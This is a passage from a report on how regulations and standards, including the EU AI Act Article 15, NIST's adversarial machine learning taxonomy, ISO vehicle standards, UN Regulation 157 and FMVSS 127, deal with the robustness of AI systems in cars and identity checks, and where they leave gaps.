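Trials are rarely independent, either. A thousand drives past the same junction on the same sunny afternoon count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. After a software update, earlier miles count fully only if engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. The calculation also doesn't account for attackers, who deliberately choose inputs that make the system fail. A safety case therefore combines road testing with simulation, searches for failures and evidence about how the system is built.

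### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). The article therefore covers all three disturbances in this report, although it does not mention missing data explicitly.

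Technical standards will define what counts as "appropriate", and their delay has postponed the rule. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 15 to a list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

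**NIST's taxonomy.** *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2025, classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For predictive models, the main classes are evasion (the adversarial perturbations treated here), poisoning and attacks on privacy. It also describes defences and their limits. The document gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary, sets no minimum standard for passing, and leaves out fog, noise and missing data unless an attacker causes them.

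**Vehicle standards.** The older safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a faulty chip. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers dangerous behaviour in a system that is working as designed, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Engineers following it identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour and look for ones they have not yet thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both approaches to AI components. For neural networks in general, the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess robustness, including formal proofs of the kind that verifiers produce. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

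United Nations Regulation 157 is binding in the countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan but not the United States. It governs systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. Such a system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, refusing to switch on or returning control to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the system must bring the car to a safe stop.

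American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets a performance level in glare or fog for a system like FSD. The regulator mostly acts afterwards by investigating defects, as in the Tesla case. A narrower 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, comes closer to prevention. It requires the system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to notify the driver. When the agency issued the rule, it gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

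These rules cover the recorded harm poorly. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to vehicle law and only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account there. The Act's list of high-risk uses also excludes AI that detects financial fraud and face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, which is the type of check both frauds defeated.
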